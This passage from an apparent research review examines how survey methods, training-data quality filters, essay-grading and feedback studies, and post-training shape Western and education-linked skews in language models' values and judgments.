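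Guessing the missing answer does not solve this problem. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B the midpoint for national pride, and this placed the model near East Asia and eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They also tried to avoid a refusal by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. This change made the religion question the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. With the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95.

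### Stability, extrapolation and steering

According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), most survey studies of models assume that a model's answers stay stable when only the format changes, that a match with a culture on some issues predicts a match on others, and that a prompt can make a model represent a given culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

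A stability test on 180 survey questions reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size can change which country a model seems to resemble. The spread between countries is a better yardstick than the spread between models, because the surveys are meant to detect differences between human populations.

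Khan and colleagues then had the models choose between cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hardly affected the preference about hierarchy. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also affected their choices. Khan and colleagues count this change as trivial, but it was not entirely so, because only the hiring manager worked for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer some letters to others.

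The extrapolation test grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions and then measured how well fewer dimensions could recover the groups. With only one or two dimensions, the result was close to chance, both for the human data and for the models' answers when they played people from those countries. The limitation therefore applies to cultural dimensions in general, not just to models. It also means that a position computed from ten questions is weak evidence of a model's views on other matters.

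In the steering test, the models answered as typical people from 15 countries. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt that Khan and colleagues had optimised on part of the data reduced this to 1.94 times, so conclusions about steering depend heavily on the prompt. Some of the distance is probably unavoidable, as it was for Wedgwood and colleagues, because a single answer is compared with a whole population's answers.

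How a model's words are chosen can affect whether it looks Western. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked a small Mistral model to reason before answering. When the model chose its words by the usual random sampling, its distance from American opinion was 0.022, within the range of distances between Western countries. When it always chose the most probable word, the distance was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

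A close average match can also be misleading. In human surveys, answers to different questions are linked. For example, people who want a larger role for religion are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links across repeated runs of each model. For the Mistral set-up with the best average match, they differed from the American links by 1.62, while no two human populations differed by more than 0.95.

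### Forced choices and free text

Most of these studies force the model to pick from a list. To test the effect of this, Khan and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently by nationality. The model again favoured some countries over others when it had four options and none was neutral, but when a fifth option, "no preference", was added, it chose that for every pair of the 11 countries.

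Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely created the preference. But the model may instead have a weak preference that it expresses only when it can't abstain. A neutral answer has no downside in a survey, and safety training may reward it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices because direct survey questions often draw neutral or cautious answers. The right format depends on the use. The neutral answer is the better guide to a chatbot that can decline to take sides, but the forced choice is more informative about a system that has to choose between two candidates.

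Models that aren't told to choose from a list of options often give answers that aren't on it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of a popular political quiz and found that many of their answers matched none of the options. Several were too nuanced for even a longer list to capture. Findings differ on how forcing models to choose affects their measured lean. In a review of earlier work, Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' choices became nearly random after a correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural alignment grew stronger without a fixed list. They also report that *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found fairly consistent answers between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

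Chetvergov and colleagues tested models on the same situations in three ways. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own. The researchers then ranked ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each set of answers expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.43 for ratings and free text, and 0.04 for a standard values questionnaire and free text. The two free-text figures may be too low, because the program used to detect values in the free text found none in almost half of the responses.

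### Do survey answers predict ordinary conversation?

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) provides the most direct test. It uses 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns, each with five plausible replies. Earlier work with 681 people had established which values went with which replies. Song and colleagues calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply, used these probabilities to rank the models' values, and compared the rankings with the models' answers to two values questionnaires.

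The two questionnaires agreed well with each other, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they felt were close to their own thinking. One explanation is that a model can easily recognise which value a questionnaire measures and give the socially desirable answer. When Song and colleagues disguised the questions, the models' answers became less consistent. The study did not observe conversations, because it scored fixed replies instead of letting the models write their own.

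A model's stated values predict its choices better when the choice closely resembles the statement. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they endorsed each of 56 values in 12 countries, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions conflicted in 15 percent of cases. Shen and colleagues emphasise a harsher measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and apparently doesn't count the many cases where the model endorsed a value and also acted on it. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines, and several other models also did worse for African and Asian countries. Survey answers may therefore be least informative about the places where the skew is most concerning.

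None of these tests measures whether a Western lean in surveys carries over into conversation. The closest evidence comes from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, which found an individualist lean in advice on personal dilemmas. That broadly fits the survey results, though the lean did not hold for every topic.

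## Do models favour the norms of highly educated people?

Qi and colleagues compared countries, so their study could not show whether a model's views are closer to graduates' views than to those of other people in the same country. A better test would group people within one country by level of education and compare the model's views with each group's.

### Opinions by level of schooling

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, covering subjects from abortion to driverless cars. Pew records its respondents' age, income, religion, politics and level of education, so the researchers could compare each model with 60 groups of Americans.

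For each question, they took the probability that the model assigned to each option except refusing, and compared this distribution with the group's distribution of answers. The score, which Liu and colleagues later used for countries, is 1 for a perfect match. Six of the models scored as follows.

| Model | Training | No high-school diploma | High-school diploma | College degree | Postgraduate degree |
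|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | Pretraining only | 0.801 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Post-trained | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Pretraining only | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.788 |
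| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Post-trained | 0.812 | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.789 |

Answers from davinci were closest to those of people who had not finished high school, and the match weakened as education increased. Text-davinci-003 showed the opposite pattern. This difference remained when the researchers shuffled the answer options. Davinci's similarity score was then 0.810 for people without a high school diploma and 0.784 for postgraduates, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.664 and 0.703. Text-davinci-003's lean towards the better educated was also strongly consistent across topics, whereas its political lean was generally liberal but conservative on religion.

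In text-davinci-003, the gap between the least and most educated (0.032) was about half the gap between liberals and the very conservative (0.060) and twice the gap between the highest and lowest incomes (0.016). Schooling, income and politics are correlated in the United States, and the study did not separate their effects, so political differences may explain part of the education gap.

The model was further than davinci from every education group, including postgraduates, for whom it scored 0.716 compared with davinci's 0.775. The drop was twice as large for people without a diploma (0.117) as for postgraduates (0.059).

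The drop occurs because text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option for most questions, and no large group of people is that united. A model with such concentrated answers will score better with groups that mostly agree, while a model that spreads its probability widely will score better with groups whose answers are scattered. This may explain why ada, the smallest model in the study, had the highest score for every level of schooling, since it is unlikely to have learned more about American opinion than models hundreds of times its size. The reversal between davinci and text-davinci-003 could therefore come partly from how divided each group is, and not only from which opinions it holds. Comparing the model with each group's most common answer would help separate these two causes. Santurkar and colleagues did that for political groups and found that text-davinci-003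 matched the dominant views of liberals and moderates, but they reported no such comparison for schooling.

Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 also does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the two have different base models. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, then improved it to make text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to imitate example answers, was almost equally close to people at every level of education. AI21's post-trained model remained closest to the least educated people, although the gap between the least and most educated narrowed from 0.039 to 0.023. Post-training may well produce a lean towards graduates, but it does not always do so. To measure its effect, researchers would need a controlled experiment in which they post-train the same base model on different data.

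One possible cause is the people who rate answers. OpenAI described the raters for an earlier model as mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, which are roughly the groups its post-trained models matched. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not publish who rated answers for the models they tested, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Telling the model which group to represent did not remove the gap. On 500 contentious questions, with whichever of three prompts worked best, text-davinci-003 scored 0.742 for college graduates and 0.732 for people without a diploma. All nine models are now at least about four years old, so these figures are weak evidence about the opinions of current models.

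### How a quality filter works

Educational norms can also enter a model earlier, when developers decide what it will read. Most of the text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, much of which consists of advertisements, menus, privacy notices and repeated fragments. Developers remove these with a quality filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, in these steps:

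1. They took about 240 million words of text assumed to be good, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, a copy of a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
2. They took another 240 million words at random from Common Crawl.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their words and short sequences of words.
4. They used the classifier to give new documents a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a document belongs with the good set.

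A developer then discards most of the low-scoring pages. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page could still be kept, while other developers have used a fixed cut-off.

This procedure scores a page by how closely it resembles the examples, so nobody has to define quality. The examples come from a narrow range of writers. One percent of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75 percent of its documents, and the largest sources are British and American news organisations such as the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban.

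The resulting score has little relation to other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Among 12,100 essays from an English test, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with human examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether to travel with a tour guide, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

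### Whose writing the filters keep

To find out whose writing the filter favoured, Gururangan and colleagues used 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. This let them compare texts of one kind by people from different backgrounds. They matched the schools to census figures for their areas. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from areas with more graduates, more expensive homes and a larger urban population.

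The effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. A school in an area where 70 percent of adults have degrees would therefore score about three points higher than one in an area where 20 percent do. By comparison, an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. All the social factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Privilege did not always go with higher scores, since public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

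The analysis of areas did not control for the articles' topics. Students in well-educated suburbs may score higher because they write more often about elections, because their prose is more formal, or both. In the separate analysis of opinion pieces, the words "I" and "you" lowered the score by about five points even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Style therefore affects the score, but it is unclear how much it contributes to the difference between areas.

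Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) tested filters on text from the open web, where adults write for many purposes. They collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing who runs the site, and extracted occupations, locations and topics from those descriptions. Then they ran another page from each site through ten filters, some measuring quality and others checking whether the page is in English.

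Across five quality filters, people in less prestigious occupations tended to have lower scores, though the relationship was small. With a filter like GPT-3's, discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove 33 percent of those by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by estate agents. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 34 percent of historians'.

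Occupational prestige is only a rough guide to schooling, and the topic of a site again explained much of the difference in quality scores. A correspondent's site resembles the news articles that the classifier was trained to rate highly, whereas a home inspector's site sells a service. In a regression on several characteristics, many topics had a stronger effect on quality scores than the writer's region or whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation.

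Some results were unexpected. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals because they can pay for editing, but nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often, even within the same topic. They also found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. One of the English checks, CLD2, nearly reversed the order of occupations. It kept 99 percent of home inspectors' pages and removed laureates' pages more often than those of any other role.

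Asian pages scored poorly for reasons related more to language than to education. The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. Many East Asian sites list industrial products, which the filters score poorly, but all four English checks gave Asian pages the lowest scores even after adjustment for topic. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained local names that the programs misclassified as foreign text. The filters could therefore remove pages written by fluent, highly educated people.

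A filter of this kind can select for educated prose without giving a model the opinions of educated people, because newspapers and encyclopaedias report many views that their writers do not hold. Davinci, the base version of GPT-3, learned from text that had passed OpenAI's original filter, yet its survey answers were closest to those of people without a high-school diploma.

### When a model decides what is educational

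More recent filters select explicitly for educational value and use a language model to judge it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best known, built by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B, an aligned model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because otherwise it tended to favour highly technical pages.

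Rating all of FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with such a large model would cost too much. The team therefore trained a much smaller model to copy Llama's ratings and used it instead. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting collection, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent of the original. They chose the threshold as a compromise between results on tests of knowledge and reasoning and results on tests of other abilities.

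The filter worked as intended. Penedo and colleagues trained two small models on equal amounts of text, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, compared with 33 percent for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57 percent, compared with 46. A developer who wants a knowledgeable model therefore has a good reason to filter this way, even if it has side effects.

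The filter also increased the share of pages on education, history and politics, and reduced the share on business, entertainment, travel and property. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was generally better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, and worse at predicting tweets in African American English, discussions on Reddit and posts on forums such as 4chan. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, and a model trained on less of it may understand its speakers less well. Penedo and colleagues measured only prediction, so their results don't show whether such a model would also give lower grades to writing in that dialect.

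In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tried to find out whether ratings of educational value depend on a page's content or on its resemblance to an encyclopaedia. They had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Then they scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu filter and two similar filters from Nvidia.

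The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two filters rose by slightly more than 0.4. Of the pages that had originally scored 2 or less, between 5 and 7 percent reached the threshold of 3 after rewriting, depending on the filter. That is a large share, given that only about 9 percent of FineWeb's text normally gets through. In a second test with the FineWeb-Edu filter, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas.

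Some of that rise may be deserved. The same facts are easier to learn from a page that is uncluttered and well ordered, and a model that rewrites 100,000 pages will sometimes add or alter content. So the experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but not that the whole rise is a mistake. Presentation is also not the main influence on the score, since most pages stayed on the same side of the threshold after they were rewritten.

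Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked three people to rate each of 100 pages by the criteria that Hugging Face had given to Llama. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama model. The raters were master's students, and the sample came from pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. Still, it suggests that the small filter's high scores come partly from the large model whose ratings it copied. In this way, one aligned model's preferences can affect which pages many later models are trained on.

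### Culture, proficiency and style in essay grades

A model's preference for textbook prose matters more directly when the model grades students. In grading, the effects of culture are easy to confuse with those of language proficiency, because students who write in a second language may differ from native speakers, and from each other, in both culture and proficiency.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used the same 12,100 test essays that Gururangan and colleagues put through their filter. The essays come from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and include 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Human examiners had placed every essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored the essays with a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 other graded essays. The model gives scores of up to 5 in half-point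 steps, and its scores matched the examiners' band in 78 percent of cases.

Comparing essays within a band removes much of the difference in proficiency, but speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish still scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The difference was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones.

These gaps are smaller than one step on the scale but large enough to move essays across a band boundary. Of the essays that examiners placed in the high band, the model agreed on 86 percent of those by German speakers but only 52 percent of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays in the low band, it raised 51 percent of the European group's to medium and 34 percent of the East Asian group's. The amount of training data does not explain these differences. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers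 and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

One explanation is a bias against East Asian ways of writing. Another is that the bands are too wide to hold proficiency constant. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and German speakers in it may cluster near 5 while Japanese speakers cluster near 4. Gayed could not decide between these explanations because the public data include only the bands, not the examiners' exact scores.

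The published figures favour the second explanation. If wide bands explain the gap, the model should give higher scores within each band to the groups that write better English overall, and it does. Ranking the 11 languages by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers had the second-highest share of high-band essays and were also among the most generously scored, ahead of Spanish and Italian speakers. Arabic speakers had one of the lowest shares and did about as badly as Chinese speakers. A simple preference for European writing would not produce this pattern. The correlation cannot rule out bias altogether, since the examiners might share the model's preferences, which would skew the bands themselves. But on present evidence, most of the gap could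 reflect real differences in English.

A cleaner design changes only the wording of an answer, not its author or argument. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026), the researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then produced three versions of each: one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

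Both models penalised them anyway when they graded essays. The average deductions were:

| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Proficiency cannot explain the penalty for informal language in the last row. Fluent native speakers use slang and contractions, and a student who writes that way has usually learned English well but not the formal register that schools teach. The models penalised informality more than three times as heavily as grammatical errors, so in these essays they mainly rewarded a school register. This is a nearly pure example of the second sense of educational skew, a preference for a taught style.

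It is harder to establish how much of the deduction was unfair. Rewriting an argument in slang without weakening it is difficult, and the researchers' human scores applied to each question, not to each version, so there is no way to tell whether a teacher with the same instructions would have deducted less. Each cell in the table is also based on only 20 essays.

In mathematics and programming, most deductions were close to zero. Only Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points from mathematics answers with non-native phrasing was statistically significant. Llama took a similar 0.35 points off informal mathematics answers, but that could be due to chance. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast with essays to subjectivity, since a model can check whether x equals 4 but has to form an impression of an essay. The scale's upper limit may also have kept differences small in mathematics, where both models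 gave most answers nearly full marks.

### Feedback on identical essays

Schools also use models to comment on drafts, and some of these tools adapt their comments to information about the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). They repeated the request for every essay with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student has an English language learner designation", and looked for words that became more or less common in the feedback.

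When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the comments turned to spelling, verb tenses and vocabulary, and words such as "evidence", "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became rarer. The essay itself was unchanged, so it contained the same language mistakes and weaknesses in argument with or without the label. A teacher might still defend some of the shift, because the label does carry information about proficiency.

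The label "Hispanic" does not indicate how well a student writes English, so it is a better test of a cultural effect. Students described as Hispanic again received more comments on English, vocabulary and formal language, and fewer on evidence and reasoning, than students described as White. Their feedback also referred more often to family and culture. Students described as Black received more praise, more encouragement to write about personal experience, and fewer corrections. Feedback for students described as Asian used words such as "respect", "mindful" and "academic" more often. The essays were identical, so proficiency and style cannot explain these differences.

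Describing the student's achievement in the prompt had a similar effect. The models gave students described as weak short instructions to correct spelling and grammar, and gave those described as strong more suggestions for developing their ideas, with words such as "consider", "nuanced" and "compelling". These suggestions teach the habits of argument that distinguish highly educated writers.

Tan and colleagues measured these shifts by counting the 20 most distinctive words for each label. For English language learners, the share of such words rose from about 4.9 to 8.7 percent of the feedback, and for Black students from 1.0 to 2.9 percent. These increases may be inflated, because the researchers appear to have selected the words for being distinctive in the same feedback where they then counted them. The distinctive words for race and gender labels also varied more between the study's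 two essay assignments. The lists for these labels overlapped by 24 to 38 percent, compared with 63 to 72 percent for labels such as low achievement or lack of motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt, but many might include a name. When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, with smaller and less consistent effects. A tool connected to a school's records could receive the labels without a teacher typing them, since those records can include race, language status and test scores.

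## How do training data and safety training produce the skew?

In August 2026, 49.5 percent of websites were in English, followed by Spanish at 6.0 percent and German at 5.9 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. These figures count a one-page site the same as a national newspaper's, and no model's training text has exactly this mixture. But Common Crawl, the archive behind much of that text, has the same imbalance. It acknowledges that English takes up too much of its data, and in December 2024 it launched a project that invites speakers of other languages to help correct this. In one of its 2026 crawls, 122 languages each account for less than 0.1 percent of the pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. Quality filters then change the mixture of languages again.

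Most models write American English when a prompt asks only for English. A large share of English in the training data does not explain this default by itself, because Indian newspapers and Nigerian forums also use English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that asking for British English weakens the default but does not always remove it.

### How much of the training data concerns culture?

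In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items, most of them from public training collections. An item counted as culturally marked if it dealt with a culture's facts, customs, preferences or biases, or mentioned things like local foods and holidays. Four of the collections represent successive stages of training.

| Kind of training | Collection | Culturally marked |
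|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Example answers to instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preferences between answers | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The preference data have a higher share of culturally marked items than the instruction data, although Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline. This is mostly because mathematics problems, which rarely mention a culture, make up 42 percent of the instruction items and only 4 percent of the preference items. If the instruction data had the same mix of subjects as the preference data, about 20 percent of them would be culturally marked, slightly more than the 17.9 percent in the preference data.

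By the same calculation, if the pretraining sample had the instruction data's mix of subjects, about 35 percent of it would be culturally marked instead of 65 percent. The shift towards mathematics, code and science therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop to 12 percent after pretraining. The rest of the drop occurred within subjects, and some of it may come from how the researchers counted.

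They labelled whole documents in the pretraining sample but only the prompts in the later collections, assuming that a prompt about culture will get an answer about culture. But an answer can be culturally specific even when the prompt has no cultural marker. For example, the answer to a request for help with a wedding toast has to assume some kind of wedding. Such answers could teach a model its defaults, and the funnel leaves them out.

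The sample took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so English made up only about an eighth of it, and the 65 percent is also not an estimate for a typical model's pretraining data. Three annotators who labelled a subset disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement can't explain a fall from 65 percent to less than 1, but it may explain the difference between 12 and 18 percent.

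A shortage of cultural material does not fully explain the skew, because a model also has to learn when the material applies. Sahu and colleagues gave a small multilingual model further training on the culturally marked part of an instruction collection. Its score on NormAd, a test of what is acceptable behaviour in different countries, rose by only 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. Training a base model on the full collection, with labels for culture, place and subject attached, worked better. The NormAd score was 8 points higher than after training on the same items without labels, though the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by a point.

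### A controlled test with mixed opinions

To test whether an imbalance in the data causes an imbalance in a model's answers, researchers have to vary the data mixture themselves, because counting items cannot show cause. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. It kept only the questions on which two American groups most often gave different answers: 200 for groups defined by party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

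For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets. The share of examples with the first group's answer, p, rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and the remaining examples gave the second group's answer. They then trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), either alone or combined with two further methods:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches a model to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one.
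- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has it produce several answers to the same question and learn from the differences in their rewards.

Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, giving five training paths. In the main experiment, all stages before the last used a balanced mixture, so that only the last stage introduced the imbalance.

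The agreement score compares how often the trained model gives each group's most common answer:

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the first and the second group. The amplification score is the extra distance from an even split:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p when p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p < 0.5

Suppose 70 percent of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the model then sides with Democrats on 80 questions and Republicans on 20. Its agreement score is 0.8, and the amplification is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. An amplification of zero would mean that the model was exactly as lopsided as its data.

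On questions that training had covered in different words, all five paths amplified the imbalance. Averaged over the paths and the unequal mixtures, the models were 5 to 14 percentage points further from an even split than their data. SFT alone and the two paths that ended with DPO amplified the imbalance most, while the two that ended with GRPO amplified it least, especially when DPO came before GRPO. This may be because DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from.

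Part of the amplification could have come from the scoring method. If researchers record only a model's most probable answer, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 70 percent will seem to choose it every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, and the amplification remained.

On questions that the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the majority in their data, but usually by less than expected from the data. For education, they ended up 12 to 18 points closer to an even split than the training mixture was. Amplification is therefore a risk mainly for subjects that come up often in post-training. These may well include abortion or immigration, but probably not most of the customs and values on which cultures differ.

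Training the models to reason before answering removed most of the amplification but not their political lean. Their agreement scores then closely matched the mix of answers in the training data, so a model trained on 80 percent Democratic answers sided with Democrats about 80 percent of the time. This closer match is an improvement only if the data are representative.

A lean can also be hard to undo. When Liu and colleagues gave a strongly partisan model a second round of SFT, a roughly balanced mixture of answers was enough to make it neutral. When they used DPO instead, balanced data barely changed the model's lean, so they needed a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting models, no mixture restored neutrality on some of the training paths that included GRPO. A developer who discovers a skew late in post-training may therefore have to do more than add the missing opinions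 in equal numbers.

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers. This is called distillation, and it can also pass on a skew. The team took pairs of models that sided with opposite groups, had each one answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, and trained smaller models on the answers. The collections were pronoun puzzles, academic multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems. In every combination, the small model trained on answers from the model that sided with the first group agreed with that group more than its counterpart did, even though neither had been trained on survey questions. The effect appeared across model families, though it was weakest in a small Qwen model. Distillation between American and Chinese developers could carry values from one country to the other in the same way.

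These experiments demonstrate a mechanism, but they do not show that it produced the WEIRD lean in commercial models. The groups are American, and the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The main training sets consist entirely of opinion questions, though the amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary tasks.

### The same models before and after post-training

Some developers release both the base and post-trained versions of a model. Comparing the two avoids the problem with davinci and text-davinci-003, which came from different base models.

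In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) put 1,320 questions in 24 languages to eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. They asked, for example, which values shape family life, and told the models to choose the place themselves. For most of the models, most answers were about a country where the prompt's language is official. Among the other countries, Japan had the most mentions (13,261), followed by the United States (9,518). The amount of text cannot explain Japan's position, since Spanish and German each account for more websites than Japanese.

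The title exaggerates the result. The count leaves out a language's own countries, so answers to English prompts could add to Japan's total but not to that of the United States. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead shrinks, with totals of 10,368 for Japan and 8,782 for the United States. The models concentrate on both countries, and each leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages.

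To see when this concentration begins, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to base and post-trained versions of the same models. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. In Llama 3.1 8B, evenness fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after post-training. The post-trained model named more countries, 174 instead of 109, but it named a few of them more often, mainly the United States and Japan. Evenness fell in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where it barely changed.

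The developer of the OLMo models publishes versions from several stages of training, so we can see when the narrowing happens. In OLMo 2 7B, most of it happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned from example answers. Evenness dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and was 0.64 at the end of training. Part of the drop may have little to do with culture, since post-training generally makes a model's answers less varied, and a base model that has not learned to answer questions may name places almost at random.

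Other evidence also shows a change in post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave models descriptions of conflicts between pairs of countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of seven base models were close to neutral, while most of the post-trained versions clearly favoured some countries, often in line with the developer's home region. They accept that a forced choice could miss a preference in a base model. Their title also overstates the contrast between humans and data, because the example answers and ratings used in post-training are data too.

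Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* tested models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences, such as whether a dinner guest in India should wait for the host or start while the food is hot. After post-training, Llama favoured personal preference much more than before, and Qwen slightly more. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm, Mistral most of all. Because Mistral is made in France, its shift is hard to explain if post-training simply instils Western individualism.

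A different skew did appear across the post-trained models. Their answers were more likely to allow personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings and to require following the norm in most of Asia and the Middle East. A user in Seoul could therefore get stricter advice than a user in Chicago who wanted the same thing.

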